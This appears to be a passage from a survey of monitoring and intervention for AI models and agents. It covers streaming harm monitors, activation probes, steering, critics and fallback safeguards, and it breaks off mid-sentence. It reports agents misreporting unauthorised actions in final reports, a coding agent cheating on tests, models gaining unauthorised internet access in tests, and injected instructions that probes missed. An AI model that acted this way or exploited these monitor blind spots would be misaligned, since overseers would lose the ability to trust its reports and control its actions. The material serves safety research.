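Token labels are expensive or crude, so some researchers do without them. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a small monitor that reads the activations of the model writing the answer. They collected 268,000 prompts and responses from ten models and gave each response one label. Most of the labels came from the language model Kimi-K2.

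The researchers have one label per answer but need a score for every token, so they assume that a harmful answer starts harmlessly and then turns harmful. Training pushes the monitor to rate the first ten tokens as harmless and to match the answer's label on the last ten. In between, it penalises scores that jump around or fall after rising. The assumption of a harmless start is wrong for an answer that is harmful from the first word, but it covers only the first ten tokens.

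Without this training, the monitor's F1 score on one test set fell from 0.84 when it judged only at the last token to 0.51 when any token could trigger an alarm. With the training, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. The first drop came entirely from false alarms, because letting more tokens trigger can't reduce the number of harmful answers caught. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares SCM, Kelp and Qwen3Guard-Stream, also counts an answer as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time.

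An F1 score doesn't show how a monitor's errors divide between missed harms and false alarms. A monitor with a score of 0.83 could catch 83% of harmful answers with 83% of its alarms correct, or catch 94% with only 75% correct. An overseer that considers a missed harm 100 times as bad as a false alarm would strongly prefer the second.

Kelp adds about 0.42 milliseconds per token, which lengthened a 1,024-token answer from 22.7 to 23.1 seconds. In another test, replacing every flagged answer with a refusal cut the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%. The model's score on a general helpfulness test fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10.

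A separate guard model can also add little delay if it works while the main model writes. *SentGuard* (2026) tests a guard that takes 36 milliseconds to check a chunk of about ten tokens. Pausing the main model for each of 16 checks added 576 milliseconds to an answer. Checking each chunk while the main model wrote the next one added 36 milliseconds, because only the last check ran after the main model had finished.

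### Forecasting an agent's next action

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested how early a monitor can foresee that an agent will take an unauthorised action. They built pairs of simulated tasks, such as exporting data or granting access, that differ only in whether a policy or a message from the owner allows the action.

Their monitor is a linear probe on the agent's activations. They compared it with a simple text classifier and with a language model that reads the agent's reasoning before judging. The table gives the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen case that leads to a violation higher than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The agents were four open-weight models with 20 to 30 billion parameters.

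| When the monitor judges | Probe | Text classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Just before it writes the tool call | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The early forecasts were barely better than guessing, even though the agent had already read everything it needed to know. An overseer would gain little by acting on them, and it can wait with little risk because the unauthorised action can't do harm until the tool call runs.

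Just before the tool call, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model. It also flagged 7% to 14% of authorised actions of the same kinds. If 3% of such actions were unauthorised, and the probe flagged 90% of those and 10% of the rest, nearly four in five flags would be false alarms. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe to screen every action and sending only the flagged ones to a slower monitor or a person.

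The probe's main advantage at this point is speed. The reasoning monitor took 33 seconds per call and used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. The probe's calculation took 9 to 19 microseconds, but the fairer comparison is with the complete gate built around it, which took 32 to 97 milliseconds and was still several hundred times faster than the monitor. For a run with 200 tool calls, the monitor would add almost two hours if the agent had to wait each time, and the gate would add 6 to 20 seconds.

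The probe seems to detect whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised, so it can miss harm when the agent is mistaken. In a separate test, attackers hid instructions in tool call results and signed them in the user's name. The agents mistook them for the user's requests, and the probe did not flag them. Refitting the probe on 29 tasks of this kind largely fixed the problem. But an agent that wrongly believes "old_build" contains only files it can regenerate would probably not trigger such a probe before deleting the folder.

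An agent's final report is an unreliable substitute for monitoring the agent as it works. When agents knowingly took an unauthorised action, their final reports misrepresented it in 5% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

### Abstentions that were no better than chance

A monitor can appear to work only because it stops many outputs. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor that withholds an agent's answer after a second tool error, or when the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The monitor takes about seven microseconds per run. The agents used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, and the test measured wrong answers, not safety.

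With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have cut it to 37.1%, so only about 4 points of the 23-point drop came from the monitor's ability to pick out wrong answers.

Even this small advantage disappeared when Gurram rescored the runs with a program that works out the correct tool results, replacing the rough text match behind those figures. The monitor abstained on 186 tasks, and GPT-4o-mini had answered 100 of them wrongly in a separate run without the monitor. A random choice of 186 tasks would be expected to include 130 wrong answers. The result gives no sign that the monitor was better than chance, but it doesn't prove that the monitor was worse, because two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of results.

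The rule about numbers was part of the problem because it also fired on list numbers and parts of dates. Checking for tool errors was more accurate, at least under the original scoring.

It is also useful to compare safety monitors with chance. A monitor that stopped 30% of outputs at random would stop about 30% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones. SCM and the agent probe are far better, because they flag a much larger share of harmful cases than of harmless ones. If a study reports only how much harm fell, readers can't tell whether the monitor detects harm or just stops a lot of outputs.

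### Looking again after the response

Some harm is recognisable only once the response is complete. Anthropic's self-assessment method, published in October 2026, has Claude assess the conversation after each response. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, so it missed less serious cases more often than serious ones.

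The 78% measures only agreement with the stronger classifier. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment would flag about 62 of those 80. Self-assessment might also flag all or none of the 20 that the classifier missed, so its true detection rate could be from 62% to 82%. The lower end is more likely if both methods overlook the same kinds of harm.

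If Anthropic also uses the stronger classifier to identify false positives, it would count a harmful conversation that only self-assessment catches as an error, making self-assessment look worse.

### Harms that nobody counts

Uncounted misses can lead an overseer to the wrong decision. In the worked example, the check flagged 90% of harmful outputs and was worth running up to an 8.3% probability of harm. Suppose the 90% came from a test whose labels missed one in nine harmful outputs, and the check misses those too. The check then detects only 80% of harmful outputs, and the overseer should stop the output without checking whenever the probability of harm is above 4.3%. At 6%, the overseer would calculate an expected loss of about 7.5 from checking, but the true expected loss would be about 13.5, which is more than the loss of 10 from stopping.

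The streaming monitors have the same problem to varying degrees. Moderation services and language models supplied most of the labels for SCM and Kelp. FreoStream learned from another guard's ratings, and GPT-5 judged its results. If the labelling model misses a harm, the answer is labelled harmless, and a monitor that also misses it is scored as correct.

Labels can also differ because people disagree about what is harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests a related guard that reads complete text on two public sets of prompts, counting content it rated "controversial" first as unsafe and then as safe. The switch lowered the guard's F1 score from 91.4 to 76.0 on one set and raised it from 68.8 to 81.3 on the other. The guard's ratings did not change, so some of its apparent misses and false alarms depend on the policy behind the labels.

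Human labels don't necessarily solve this. In Gurram's study, three people labelled 100 runs and all agreed on 91. His scoring program could check 85 of these runs, and it disagreed with the majority on 18. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of those cases, and the other two were unclear. The labellers had compared each answer with a task description that didn't include the right answer, so they often accepted plausible results from agents that had never called a tool.

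One alternative is to test monitors against what happened later. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected real coding sessions in which a user eventually objected to one of the agent's decisions. They gave monitors only the part before the objection and asked them to identify the decision. None of the eight models scored above 0.52 out of 1. The sessions concern decisions a user would want to check, which aren't necessarily harmful, and they leave out decisions that users didn't notice.

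Researchers can also plant harmful cases and count how many the monitor misses, as Anthropic's vendor did when it inserted dangerous commands into coding sessions. But planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, and they cover only the kinds of harm someone has thought of.

An overseer may have to search almost everything to find rare incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on four cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the open internet. One happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. If each incident filled one transcript, a random sample would have needed more than half of the 481 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one incident.

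## Does correcting a model partway through improve the result?

When a monitor fires in time, the overseer can stop the run or try to correct it. A correction can save the good work done so far, but the agent still has to use the correction and finish the task. If the alarm was false, correcting the agent can spoil a run that was going well. Most of the evidence is about agents that fail at tasks rather than agents that do harm, and in several experiments correction made the agents fail more often.

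### Undoing, warning and steering

One way to correct a run is to undo a step. The software in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the environment's state and the agent's history before each action. It can later restore both and let the agent try again, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

An overseer can also add a warning to what the agent reads, as *AgentTether* does. A warning is easy to add, but it doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, such as deleting the folder "old_build".

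The third way is to alter the model's activations as it writes. Researchers usually compute a steering vector $v$ by averaging the activations on examples of wanted and unwanted text and taking the difference. At token $t$, the software changes the activations $h_t$ to

$$h_t + \alpha\, g(h_t)\, v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1. With $g$ fixed at 1, the software steers every token. Conditional steering raises $g$ only when the activations look like those of unwanted text. The method CAST switches the gate fully on or off. DSAS, from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), sets it in proportion to how strongly a probe detects the unwanted behaviour.

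### What conditional steering does to ordinary ability

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Gemma-3, Google's four-billion-parameter model, using prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. It measured ability by the average probability the model gave to the right answer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The paper also adds its own method, also called GAPS, which steers only the activation components that currently look more like unwanted text than wanted text.

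| Method | Toxic continuations | Probability of the right answer on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 0.586 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 0.570 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 0.569 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 0.573 |

DSAS removed almost half of the toxic text and lowered the MMLU score by 1.3 points. Within a fixed limit on lost ability, adding GAPS to DSAS cut toxic continuations to 0.48%. Both conditional methods also disturbed ordinary text less than constant steering did at the same level of toxicity. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that conditional steering often worked about as well as constant steering, with fewer side effects on other behaviours.

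Activation capping is another conditional method. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that corresponds to the model's usual helpful persona. If the component along that direction falls below a limit, the software raises it to the limit. Otherwise it changes nothing. In two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. The attacks all relied on having the model play a character, and the researchers chose the best of many settings on these same tests, so capping may work somewhat less well on other attacks and tests.

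In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) applied capping to a coding agent that could pass garbled tests only by cheating. They noticed that the activations tended to spike shortly before the agent cheated, which suits capping because it acts only when activations pass a limit. They report significantly less cheating with little loss of ability.

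Standard ability tests can miss some of the damage from steering. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering settings that reduced performance on protected benchmarks by no more than 1%, 3% or 5%, and found that they could still harm other abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that stronger steering generally had larger side effects, especially on prompts unlike those used to develop it.

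### A good critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested warning agents and undoing their steps, using agents built on three language models. Their critic, a monitor with 0.6 billion parameters, learned to predict failure from 7,636 steps of past runs. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it scored a randomly chosen failing case higher than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time.

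When the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the latest action or kept it and added a warning that the task might fail. The agent had 15 actions per task, and the software could intervene up to three times. The researchers tested four versions, using each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones.

The table gives the share of tasks completed in three sets. HotPotQA has questions that require combining several facts, GAIA has assistant tasks that involve web searches and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text.

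| Tasks and model | No critic | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
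| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax lost about 26 points even in the best version, partly because it often ran out of steps. The share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. In one example with Qwen, the agent immediately identified which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, the agent began to search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent never gave its answer.

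On HotPotQA, the critic spoiled only runs in which the agent would otherwise have succeeded within its first step or two. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend not intervening before step 2. But waiting too long can also reduce success. On ALFWorld, Qwen's success rate reached as much as 7.9% when the software could undo steps, but it was only 4.3%, lower than with no critic, when the software had to wait until after step 5 to do so.

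### Recoveries and disruptions

To explain these results, Vasudev and colleagues compare the same tasks with and without the critic. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without it. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that succeed with the critic. The disruption rate $d$ is the share of the original successes that fail with it. The success rate therefore changes by

$$pr - (1-p)d.$$

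This is positive when $pr > d - pd$, or $p(r+d) > d$, so intervention helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

If the critic rescues the same fraction of failures as it spoils of successes, it helps only when the agent would otherwise fail more than half the time. This explains how the same critic can help on hard tasks and hurt on easier ones.

On a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time, with $r$ about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of $0.56/0.68$, or 82%, so the rule predicted a gain. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best of four versions raised success by 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. The paper reports a 1.4% probability of a gain this large by chance, but a standard correction for testing four versions raises that to about 5.6%.

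The rule predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. With the pilot's $r$ and $d$ and the full test's failure rate of 94%, the formula gives a gain of about 8 points, but undoing steps gained at most 2.1 points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot like this, with 50 to 100 tasks, before anyone deploys a critic. The overseer should turn the critic on only if $p$ exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. Within the pilot, $p$ exceeds the threshold exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions. The separate rates $r$ and $d$ are useful if the overseer expects a different failure rate in deployment, provided $r$ and $d$ stay the same.

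A pilot this small can detect a large drop in success but not a modest gain. The ALFWorld figures are consistent with 150 runs, with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions among 16 successes. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. A critic with no real effect would produce a split at least as favorable as 16 recoveries to 9 disruptions about one time in nine. MiniMax's drop on HotPotQA, about 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks, is large enough to detect even in a sample this small.

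Some recoveries and disruptions are due to chance, because an agent may fail a task once and succeed the next time even without a critic. The pilot should include a second run without the critic to separate the critic's effect from chance.

The paper's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, which would be a clear gain, yet no version raised GLM's success rate on either benchmark. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence than the pooled values of $r$ and $d$.

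### Would a better critic have helped?

The researchers also trained critics with 14 billion parameters. With the same training settings, the larger critic's AUROC was 0.905, and the best of four configurations reached 0.927, but neither beat the smaller critic. They suggest that the training data was too narrow for a larger model to help. They tested the larger critics only on prediction, not on live agents.

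To estimate what a perfect critic could achieve, they then counted only interventions on runs that would otherwise fail. On HotPotQA, undoing steps would raise success by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would raise it by 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively, though no real overseer can always tell which result is better.

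Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent responds to being interrupted. This fits the gains, which stay small even with perfect prediction, but not the losses. MiniMax lost about 26 points with the real critic and would have gained 4 with a perfect one.

The disruption rate $d$ depends on both the critic and the agent. If the critic interrupts a share $f$ of the runs that would succeed, and a share $x$ of the interrupted runs then fail, $d = fx$. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a low $f$, because AUROC measures only ranking, and $f$ also depends on the threshold. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic intervened three or more times on 78, though Qwen would have failed only 42 without the critic. The critic must therefore have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded.

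Changing the threshold didn't solve this. The best setting for Qwen still left success 3 points below the baseline. Random interruptions, made as often as the critic's, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic, so the critic's predictions helped very little in live use.

### Corrections that help

A perfect critic brings only small gains when it undoes one step or gives a generic warning, but more specific advice can help much more. *RIPPLE* (2026) returned a coding agent to the same point in a run and changed only the criticism it received. Compared with no criticism, a specific diagnosis raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, a generic one of the same length and style raised it by 2.2, and a wrong one lowered it by 14.2.

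*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) trained a critic to give useful advice instead of predicting failure. The critic wrote 16 pieces of advice at one point in a run, and the agent continued from there once with each. The training rewarded the advice that led to success. The agent decided when to ask for help, up to three times per task. On ALFWorld, a small Qwen agent succeeded 23.8% of the time alone, 20.2% with an untrained critic and 49.7% with the trained one.

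A more capable critic doesn't necessarily give better advice. On one set of questions, Kimi K3, a much larger model than the small trained critic, succeeded 38.6% of the time alone, 30.2% with advice from an untrained copy of itself, and 51.0% with advice from the small critic.

Undoing steps works better when the agent keeps what it learned from the failed attempt. In Yu and colleagues' system, a reviewer decides whether to go back, picks the latest checkpoint from before the problem, and saves lessons from the abandoned steps. On simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, undoing steps alone gave 69.4% success, saving lessons alone 70.5%, and doing both 76.8%. On ALFWorld, an older method that undoes steps cut the same model's success from 85.8% to 62.7%, while the new system raised it to 94.0%.

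The effect of timing is less clear. In *RIPPLE*, delaying the criticism reduced recovery by 16.9 points. In *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026), moving a monitor's warnings to other points in the run made no detectable difference. The measurable gain came from the information on how to recover. But the uncertainty in that comparison was about five points either way.

An overseer also needs to know whether a given correction will help a given run. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents out-of-date information about their surroundings, then continued each run from the same point twice, once with a fresh look at the surroundings and once without. They removed random variation from the model's choices, so luck could not explain the differences. When the information was out of date, looking again turned 17 of 106 runs from failure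 to success and 10 from success to failure. When the information was correct, it turned 2 runs from failure to success and 6 from success to failure.

They then trained a rule that estimates the probability of success without the correction, $p_0$, and with it, $p_1$. One of its conditions for intervening is

$$(1-p_0)\,p_1 \ge \lambda\, p_0\,(1-p_1).$$

The left side is high when the run will probably fail without the correction and succeed with it, and the right side is high in the opposite case. The rule used $\lambda = 2$, which counts a spoiled run twice as much as a rescued one. In 300 new runs, it rescued 11 and spoiled 2, raising success from 70.3% to 73.3%. A simpler rule that intervened about as often, in response to suspicious observations, raised success by 2 percentage points, and the difference between the two rules could be due to chance.

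A prediction that a run will fail doesn't show whether intervening could save it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibration Is Not Control* that when the predicted probability of failure was above 70%, intervening was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the prediction can't separate the two groups, because it doesn't change how runs are ranked by risk. When the researchers trained the same kind of monitor to predict the value of intervening instead, the average loss compared with the best choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, where success is worth about 1.

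### When a missed harm is worse than a spoiled task

All these success rates treat a rescued run and a spoiled one as equally important. For safety, let $p$ be the probability of harm, $r$ the share of harmful runs that a correction makes safe, and $d$ the share of acceptable runs that it spoils. If $H$ is the harm avoided by a rescue and $W$ is the value lost when a good run is spoiled, correcting is better than continuing when

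$$p\,r\,H > (1-p)\,d\,W, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{dW}{rH+dW}.$$

With the ALFWorld rates of 12% and 56%, the threshold is 82% if $H$ equals $W$, 32% if $H$ is ten times $W$, and 4.5% if $H$ is 100 times $W$. So a correction that lowers the overall success rate may still be worthwhile if it prevents severe harm.

But stopping may be even better. A failing task is worth nothing whether or not the agent finishes it, so stopping it saves only the tokens the agent would have used. Stopping a harmful run prevents the rest of the harm, even if the task never gets done. In the formula, $r$ and $d$ are both 100% for stopping.

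The next table uses the earlier losses of 1,000 for a harmful output and 10 for stopping, and adds a loss of 10 for each good run that a correction spoils. The weak correction uses the ALFWorld rates, while the strong one makes 90% of harmful runs safe and spoils 10% of good ones.

| Probability of harm | Continue | Weak correction | Strong correction | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
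| 1% | 10.0 | 14.3 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 49.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 20% | 200.0 | 180.5 | 20.8 | 10 |

The weak correction is never the best choice, because it leaves 88% of the harm. The strong correction is best between about 0.11% and 9.1%, and above 9.1% the overseer should stop the run. If software can hold back the agent's next action, the overseer can also correct first and stop only if the new proposal still looks harmful.

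Intervention may work better for preventing unsafe actions than for rescuing failing tasks. An agent that is failing a task has to find a solution it had missed, while an agent about to delete "old_build" only has to do something else. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes software that blocks tool calls forbidden by formal rules. In simulated customer service, agents without the software made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, and agents with it made none. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the software and 70.9% when it explained each block, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when it blocked calls without an explanation, a small but statistically clear loss.

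*ToolSafe* (2026) found a similar benefit from feedback. Ending a run at the first sign of an attack improved safety but noticeably reduced how much legitimate work the agent completed. Giving the agent feedback also improved safety, and it often preserved or increased that work.

Safety corrections can also cause harm. In tests of coding agents, *AgentGuard* (2026) counted 129 runs that its interventions made safer, 100 of them with no loss of legitimate work, and 7 that they made less safe. Such cases matter most when harm is rare, because nearly every run is then safe to begin with and could be made worse. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer that corrects every run might fix 90% of the harmful ones. It would still do more harm than good if it made more than about one in 1,100 safe runs equally harmful.

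## What do stopping, switching models and asking a person cost?

The worked example counted every stopped output as a loss of 10 units, whatever the user got instead. But a user who gets a slightly weaker answer loses less than one who gets no answer, and a developer who has to approve a command loses a few minutes and some concentration. The sizes of these losses determine when the overseer should intervene and how much checking it should do first.

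### Falling back to a weaker model

When Claude Fable 5's classifiers fire, a weaker model answers instead. At the launch in June 2026, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic used this fallback for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

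Suppose an answer from the weaker model costs a user with a harmless request 3 units, compared with 10 for no answer, and a missed harm still costs 1,000. An overseer that can't run a check should then intervene when the probability of harm is above 0.3%, instead of 1%. If it can run the earlier check, it should do so when the probability is between about 0.07% and 2.3%, instead of between 0.11% and 8.3%.

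| Probability of harm | Continue | Fall back at once | Check, then fall back if flagged | Best choice | Best choice if the overseer can only stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 3 | 0.70 | Continue | Continue |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 3 | 0.75 | Check | Continue |
| 0.5% | 5.00 | 3 | 1.16 | Check | Check |
| 5% | 50.00 | 3 | 5.78 | Fall back | Check |
| 20% | 200.00 | 3 | 21.16 | Fall back | Stop |

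The upper limit moves most because, at a 5% probability of harm, the harmful outputs that the check misses cause an average loss of 5 units, which is already more than the loss from using the fallback.

A cheaper intervention also makes checks less valuable. A check saves most when the probability of harm is $s/L$, where continuing and intervening cost the same. With the earlier symbols, it then saves

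$$s\,(h-f)\left(1-\frac{s}{L}\right)$$

before its own price. That is about 8.4 when intervening costs 10 and about 2.5 when it costs 3. An overseer with a good fallback should therefore never pay more than 2.5 for this check.

False alarms can add up even when each one is only a small inconvenience. If nearly all flagged sessions were harmless, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would inconvenience users as much overall as refusals in 1.5%.

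The calculation assumes that the weaker model does no harm. Suppose instead that it would do 10% of the harm the stronger one would have done. Falling back to it then costs $3 + 100p$, which exceeds the cost of stopping, 10, when $p$ is above 7%. So without a check, the overseer should let the output continue at low probabilities of harm, fall back at moderate ones and stop at high ones. Harm from the fallback model is a real concern. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1, the September update, ran on that model.

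### Before the answer or partway through it

The launch figure of under 5% includes both fallbacks that happen before the answer starts and those that happen partway through it. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memories, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's message is harmless.

Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens when a classifier fires before or during an answer. If it fires before any output, the user waits a little longer and gets a complete answer from the fallback model. If it fires partway through a streamed answer, the text already sent remains and the fallback model continues from there. The fallback model receives that text but not the first model's reasoning. In this case, the overseer prevents only the harm in the remaining text. If the software delivers answers in one piece, it discards the partial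 answer and the fallback model starts again.

One false alarm can affect many answers. In Claude's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same request may then trigger the classifier again. For developers who have set up automatic fallback, Anthropic's servers send later requests in the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids attempts that the classifier would probably block again. But if each weaker answer is a loss of 3, a false alarm on the third turn of a twenty-turn conversation could mean a total loss of 54, over five times the loss from a single refusal.

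The default is also different for developers, whose flagged requests return a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. The same false alarm might therefore cost 3 in the chat app and 10 in a product built on the model. Ordinary error monitoring doesn't detect the refusal because it arrives as a technically successful response. An agent that starts other agents needs a separate fallback setting for each.

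If a request is blocked partway through the model's output, Anthropic bills for everything the model had written by then. If it is blocked before any output, Anthropic charges only in the categories where it measures few false positives, which include biology but not cybersecurity. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and restricting it to those categories keeps most legitimate users from paying for the classifier's mistakes.

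### What a wide safety margin costs

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless and calls these its "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin reduces missed harms, and it also means that someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards will often reach only harmless material.

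Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says it did so because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Blocking a whole subject ignores nearly all the evidence in each request, so the decision depends on how common harm is in that subject. If one biology request in a million were dangerous, sending them all to Opus would make sense only if a missed harm were at least a million times as bad as a fallback, which it could be if the harm were help with a biological weapon.

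The margin then widened in cybersecurity. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same ones. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic therefore accepted more false alarms to prevent something that did little harm beyond what other models already allowed.

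According to paddo, many users were convinced in July that Fable 5 had become less capable, until outside testers found that the model was unchanged and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

Benchmarks give a rough measure of the loss. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and paddo reports that Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, though the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they caused at least one attempt in twenty to fail, and they must have intervened more often than that because Opus would have completed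 some of the interrupted tasks anyway.

In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Staff had rewritten the rules behind the training data to exempt harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, and asked experts to comment. The company verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

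Out of every 1,000 requests that would previously have fallen back, 850 now get an answer from Fable 5. At 3 units each, this avoids a loss of 2,550 units. If a missed harm is a loss of 1,000 units, the change is worthwhile as long as no more than two of the 850 are harmful. If a missed harm is a loss of a million units, the change is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 330,000 are harmful. By the rule for rare events given earlier, showing that with 95% confidence would take about a million examples, all harmless. Showing that a new classifier is safe enough takes far more testing than showing that it is much less annoying.

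The term "false positive" also leaves out some false alarms. Anthropic uses it for requests that the classifier was not meant to block. A drug developer with a legitimate question about molecular design gets the weaker model, even though Fable 5's answer would have been acceptable. That is a false alarm, but it doesn't count as a false positive because the classifier is working as intended.

Axios reports that Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes an even wider safety margin in cybersecurity, because the model is more capable, but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

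Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic directs organisations with beneficial work in these fields to apply for Mythos through its recently expanded verification programmes. The Opus line now also uses fallback, but for a narrower set of requests.

Vetting users helps because it changes the probability of harm before anyone reads the request. Suppose an attacker is 50 times as likely as a legitimate user to send a particular request. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the probability of harm is about 4.8%, and the overseer should fall back. If vetting reduces that to one user in 100,000, the probability is about 0.05%, and the overseer should let the same request through without checking it.

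### Interventions that users can't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that acted without notifying the user. When a request concerned the development of cutting-edge language models, the system made the answer less effective by changing the prompt, steering the activations or adding a small set of trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

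Anthropic dropped the secrecy within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's apology and explanation. According to Anthropic, users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which allowed the company to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now considers that the wrong tradeoff, and flagged requests of this kind now visibly fall back as well.

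The original argument accounted for how often false alarms happened but gave too little weight to the harm each one did. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request or try another model. A researcher who unknowingly gets a degraded answer may spend days on it, or conclude that a sound idea doesn't work. If a hidden false alarm does 100 units of harm and a visible one does 3, the hidden safeguard is better for users only if it causes fewer than 3% as many false alarms. This comparison omits the effect on other people, who have a reason to distrust any poor answer once they know about hidden interventions.

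The need for secrecy also seems to have been temporary. By September, the safeguard was visible and Anthropic listed the development of cutting-edge models among the categories with few false positives. Willison wanted the company to stop refusing such requests altogether.

### Reviewers who get tired

Asking a person costs the developer's time and delays the agent. It also makes the person less careful with the next request. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this last cost. In his simulation, a reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first $C$ reviews and then gets steadily worse. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

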